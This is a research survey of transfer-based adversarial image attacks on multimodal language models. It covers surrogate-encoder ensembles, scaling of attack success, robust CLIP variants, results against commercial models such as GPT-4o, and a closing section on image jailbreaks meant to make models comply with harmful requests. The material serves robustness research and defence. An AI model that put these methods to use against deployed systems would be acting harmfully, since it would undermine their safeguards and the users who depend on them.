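A multimodal model joins an image encoder $e$ to a language model $h$ through a connector $p$. For an image $x$ and a question $q$, the answer is

$$F(x,q)=h\big(p(e(x)),\,q\big)$$

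*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes how LLaVA, a widely studied open model, connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model. A connector turns the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model receives for words. Developers first train only the connector, on captioned images, and then train it together with the language model on questions and instructions about images. In the standard recipe, the CLIP encoder stays frozen.

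Multimodal models use different encoders. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use CLIP ViT-L/14, BLIP-2 uses the CLIP variant EVA-CLIP, and InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL each use an encoder of another design.

### Why attackers match representations

PGD normally raises the loss for an image's true label. A multimodal model has no fixed list of labels, and the loss for an answer depends on a question the attacker may not know. So, as in the attacks on fine-tuned classifiers, the attacker alters the image to change the encoder's output, which is all the language model receives of the image.

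An untargeted attack reduces the similarity between the altered image's vector and the original's:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(e(x+\delta),\,e(x)\big)$$

A targeted attack instead makes the adversarial image's vector more similar to that of another picture or a caption. In 2023, Yunqing Zhao and colleagues used such objectives against open multimodal models, and Dong and colleagues used surrogate encoders against Google's chatbot Bard.

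The objective needs no shared classes, so an attacker can combine surrogates with different architectures, vector lengths and training losses. However, CLIP's loss uses one vector for the whole image, while LLaVA passes a separate vector for each patch to its language model. Matching the whole-image vector doesn't guarantee that the patch vectors match too.

### The number of encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested how transfer grows with the number of CLIP encoders. They made universal perturbations (fixed patterns that the attacker can add to any image) with a budget of 12/255. At each step, their method picks a few encoders from a larger pool, favouring those that the current pattern fools least. They tested the patterns on nine CLIP encoders and four open multimodal models, and kept all the targets' encoders out of the pool.

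The table gives the percentage of the target's clean score that is lost under attack, so mistakes the target makes without an attack don't count as successes. The first column of results uses average zero-shot accuracy over eight datasets. The others use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, on the COCO photo dataset.

| Encoders in the pool | Zero-shot classification | OpenFlamingo-3B | LLaVA-7B | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 |
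|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 34.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 39.6 | 21.0 | 23.2 | 44.8 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 52.9 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 53.3 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 64.1 |

Adding encoders strengthens the attack against every target in the table, but by different amounts. On LLaVA-7B, even the largest pool lowers the caption score by less than a third. There are exceptions outside the table, such as MiniGPT-4 on VizWiz, a set of questions asked by blind people, where the loss was between 4.0% and 6.8% for every pool size.

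The pool of encoders seems to matter more than the rule for picking from it, although Huang and colleagues credit the rule with much of their method's success. With 16 encoders, picking at random gave 66.9% on zero-shot classification, compared with 69.2% for their rule and 48.4% for a single encoder, so random picking achieved almost nine tenths of the gain. Using one encoder per step also did about as well as using all 16 at every step, so the attacker needs a variety of encoders over the whole run more than gradients from many encoders at each step.

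Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, propose a formula for the growth. (This is a different group from the one that attacked Clarifai.com in 2016.) They made targeted examples at 8/255 on up to 64 ordinary image classifiers and found that the success rate roughly followed

$$\text{success}=\alpha\log T+C$$

for $T$ surrogates, with constants $\alpha$ and $C$ that depend on the target and other settings. Each doubling of $T$ then adds the same number of points. The pattern also held when they showed the examples to LLaVA-1.5-7B, DeepSeek-VL-7B and Phi-3-vision, although these multimodal models were harder to fool than classifiers.

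The formula can't hold indefinitely, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. In Huang and colleagues' zero-shot results, the first four doublings of the number of encoders add about 5 points each, the next adds 4.4 and the last adds 2.0. But on BLIP-2's captions, the gain per doubling is still growing at 64 encoders.

A simple calculation shows why extra surrogates help less and less. Suppose that all models have input gradients of length 1, and that any two of them, including the target, have a cosine of $c$. The average of $T$ surrogate gradients then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

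$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}+\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)c}}$$

For $c=0.1$, this is 0.10 with one surrogate, 0.25 with 16 and 0.30 with 64, and it can never exceed 0.32. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each surrogate but not what is peculiar to the target, so an attacker who has reached that limit needs surrogates more like the target.

### Which encoders to combine

The surrogate's architecture can make a large difference to transfer. Huang and colleagues also tested other groups' published universal perturbations, including three methods with versions made on different CLIP encoders. With ETU, the zero-shot loss was 25.2% from a ResNet-50 and 49.8% from a ViT-B/16. With C-PGC, it was about 24% from a ResNet-101 and 50% to 52% from a ViT-B/16. AdvCLIP hardly transferred from either a ResNet-101 or a ViT-B/16, with a loss of about 3% from each. Seven of the nine targets were transformers,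 which favours the transformer surrogates. But in Huang and colleagues' own tests, ResNet encoders also did poorly against transformers, while transformer encoders could fool ResNets.

Among transformer surrogates, patch size affects transfer. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared surrogates from CLIP, BLIP-2 and DINOv2 and found that transfer was hardest between encoders with different patch sizes, which fits the idea that a transformer's gradient follows its patch grid. Among pairs of encoders with a single patch size, 32-pixel patches worked best against Claude 3.7 (released in February 2025), while patches of 14 or 16 pixels worked better against GPT-4o (May 2024) and Gemini 2.5 (March 2025). A mixture of three patch sizes gave the most balanced results. These results don't establish the patch sizes of the commercial models'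 encoders, because the surrogates in each pair may differ in other ways too.

The target's training objective seems to matter as well, though the evidence is thin. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on multimodal agents that have to respect price limits, reports these success rates by target encoder:

| Target encoder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP-8B | 52% |
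| SigLIP-SO400M | 45% |
| InternViT-6B | 39% |

The paper concludes that the attack partly exploits the geometry of CLIP's vectors, but describes the test as preliminary and the values as rounded. It also counts SigLIP as a non-CLIP encoder, whereas Huang and colleagues treat it as a CLIP variant with a different loss, since both learn by matching images with text. The four encoders also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

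Meta-UAP, a universal perturbation method developed for image classifiers, caused a zero-shot loss of up to 50.8% on the CLIP encoders, slightly more than Huang and colleagues' pattern from a single CLIP encoder (48.4%). But on the four multimodal models, the single-encoder pattern did better in 14 of 16 comparisons. The groups may have used different attack settings, but the contrast suggests that classifiers share enough with CLIP encoders for perturbations to transfer between them, and that CLIP surrogates have an advantage when a language model has to describe the result.

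The effect of the surrogate's training data and size is less clear. Huang and colleagues' method most often picked large transformers trained on several different web datasets, and they conclude that varied training data is important. But the method picks encoders that are hard to fool. This makes them useful additions to a pool but doesn't show that they are good surrogates on their own. When each architecture was used alone, perturbations made with the medium-sized ViT-B transferred relatively well. Training data does affect how the perturbations look, since encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures produced patterns that looked like such pictures. The images used to make the perturbation hardly mattered.

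### Results on commercial models

Liu and colleagues report success rates of over 90% against GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and over 80% against other commercial multimodal models, using a group of CLIP encoders as surrogates. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports much lower rates against GPT-4o, though it tested agents on a different task. Its success rate was 13% with the open model Qwen-VL as the surrogate, 16% with LLaVA-1.6, and 41% with both together. Adding two more models raised the rate only to 45%. Combining two surrogates that differ in the right way can evidently help more than adding further models.

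These rates are for specific model versions. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 with newer models, which may have new encoders. Researchers have begun to test later models, including GPT-5.4 in *Grounding-Driven Attack*.

The choice of surrogates has changed less. *Grounding-Driven Attack* uses CLIP ViT-L/14 for all its encoder attacks. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses three CLIP encoders to attack 15 models. CLIP's reputation as a surrogate rests partly on habit, because few experiments compare it with encoders from other families on equal terms.

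### Standard and robust encoders inside LLaVA

Wang, Zheng and colleagues isolated the encoder's effect by changing only the encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compared the standard CLIP ViT-L/14 with three robust versions, FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP. They ran PGD through the whole system to make the correct answer less likely, using 500 image questions that every version had answered correctly. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that became wrong, first at 4/255 and then at 16/255.

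| Surrogate encoder | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | Sim-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 / 39.6 (direct) | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| FARE | 2.2 / 31.0 | 13.8 / 34.6 (direct) | 7.0 / 25.0 | 11.6 / 33.4 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 / 28.2 | 6.4 / 34.6 | 13.8 / 35.8 (direct) | 6.2 / 34.8 |
| Sim-CLIP | 2.4 / 29.8 | 11.8 / 32.6 | 6.0 / 23.8 | 12.8 / 33.2 (direct) |

Adversarial examples from the standard CLIP encoder fooled the robust versions at most 0.8% of the time, even at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Every system used the same connector and language model, so sharing those parts isn't enough to produce transfer. In the other direction, examples from robust surrogates rarely fooled the CLIP system at 4/255, but at 16/255 they reached more than 70% of the direct attack's success.

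Among the robust encoders, adversarial examples seem to transfer better between those trained in similar ways. Malik and colleagues explain that FARE and Sim-CLIP both keep the encoder's outputs close to CLIP's original ones, while TeCoA comes from work on zero-shot classification. At 4/255, adversarial examples transferred between FARE and Sim-CLIP achieved 86% to 91% of the direct attack's success, compared with 43% to 51% for every pairing with TeCoA.

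These relative rates are probably too high because the direct attack was weak. It fooled the CLIP system on only 39.6% of questions at 16/255. In Malik and colleagues' tests, a stronger combination of attacks at 4/255 left a CLIP-based LLaVA with almost no correct answers on the same question dataset.

CLIP surrogates also do badly against robust image classifiers. In *The Scissors Effect* (2026), three robust CIFAR-10 classifiers misclassified 8% to 17% of the adversarial images made with a CLIP ViT-B/32. Those rates include images the classifiers would have gotten wrong anyway, and such classifiers often misclassify about as many unperturbed images, so the perturbations may have added very few errors. The paper describes CLIP's gradients as similar to those of standard models, probably because contrastive training doesn't smooth them as adversarial training does.

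### Shared encoder, shared data or similar representations

Wang, Zheng and colleagues' three robust encoders all derive from CLIP, so their results can't separate the effect of robustness from the effect of that shared origin. Malik and colleagues' transfer tests come closer to doing so because, besides CLIP and FARE, they include two large robust encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which other researchers had trained adversarially on web images and captions and then on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues trained a LLaVA system for each encoder. The table gives CIDEr caption scores on COCO at 8/255, where a lower score means a more successful attack.

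| Surrogate encoder | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.3 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 (direct) | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 (direct) | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 (direct) | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 (direct) |

FARE's examples reduce the CLIP system's score by about 65%, while those from the two AdvXL encoders reduce it by 10% to 12%. All three surrogates are robust, but only FARE started from CLIP's weights. This is good evidence that starting from CLIP's weights improves transfer, although FARE's training also kept its outputs similar to CLIP's, so the comparison can't separate the effect of inherited weights from that of similar representations. The AdvXL encoders are also much larger.

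Adversarial examples made with FARE hardly affect the AdvXL systems, which suggests that examples don't transfer between encoders just because both are robust. Examples made with CLIP also hardly affect FARE, which was fine-tuned from CLIP, so a shared origin isn't enough for transfer when adversarial training has removed the features that the attack relies on.

The surrogate doesn't need to include the target's encoder either. Huang and colleagues excluded the targets' encoders from their pool, yet their patterns still harmed all four multimodal models. Shared training data could explain some of this transfer. Several of the public datasets used to train these encoders come from Common Crawl, a web archive, so encoders trained on differently named datasets may have learned from many of the same pictures. None of these experiments controls for the overlap. A fair test would be to train encoders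 with the same architecture and objective on separate halves of a web dataset, then compare transfer between them with transfer between encoders trained on the same half.

Results on commercial models can't settle the question, because their developers seldom disclose the encoder or its training data. A high success rate against GPT-4o could mean that it contains a relative of CLIP, or only that its encoder learned similar representations from similar images.

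### Changing a description and changing behaviour

High success at altering descriptions seems to conflict with *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). That study used more than 40 open models to test images optimized to make multimodal models comply with harmful requests. The images always worked on the models they were optimized against but almost never on others. Sharing an image encoder or a language model with the target made no difference, and optimizing an image against eight models at once didn't help.

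Attacks transferred only between very similar models. When models had the same starting weights and differed only in some extra training data, Claude 3 Opus rated the target's responses 40% to 60% for harmfulness, compared with about 15% before the attack and 87.5% on the attacked model. Transfer also weakened as one model continued training. After two more passes through the data, the score was about 40%, not far above a baseline of about 30%. Attacks on eight very similar surrogates together came close to the maximum on most targets, but they failed against a model whose connector had gone through a separate first stage of training.

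The two kinds of result are consistent, given what each attack has to achieve. To change a description, the attacker has to make the encoder's output resemble its output for some other ordinary picture. Developers train every connector and language model to describe such outputs correctly, so the attack should produce the wrong description in any system whose encoder responds similarly.

No ordinary picture makes a model stop refusing, so an attack on behaviour has to find an unusual encoder output $v$ that happens to make one language model misbehave. That model receives $p(v)$, where $p$ is its connector. A separately trained connector $p'$ may turn $v$ into something quite different, because developers train $p$ and $p'$ to agree on ordinary pictures but not on $v$. This would explain why sharing an encoder was not enough for transfer and why a change in the connector's training stopped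 transfer completely.

The explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments also differ in their surrogates, targets and measures of success. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim transferable attacks of this kind are impossible. One could test the explanation by using the same surrogates to make images that cause wrong descriptions and images that change behaviour, then trying both on systems that differ only in the connector. If the explanation is right, only the first kind should still work when the connector changes.
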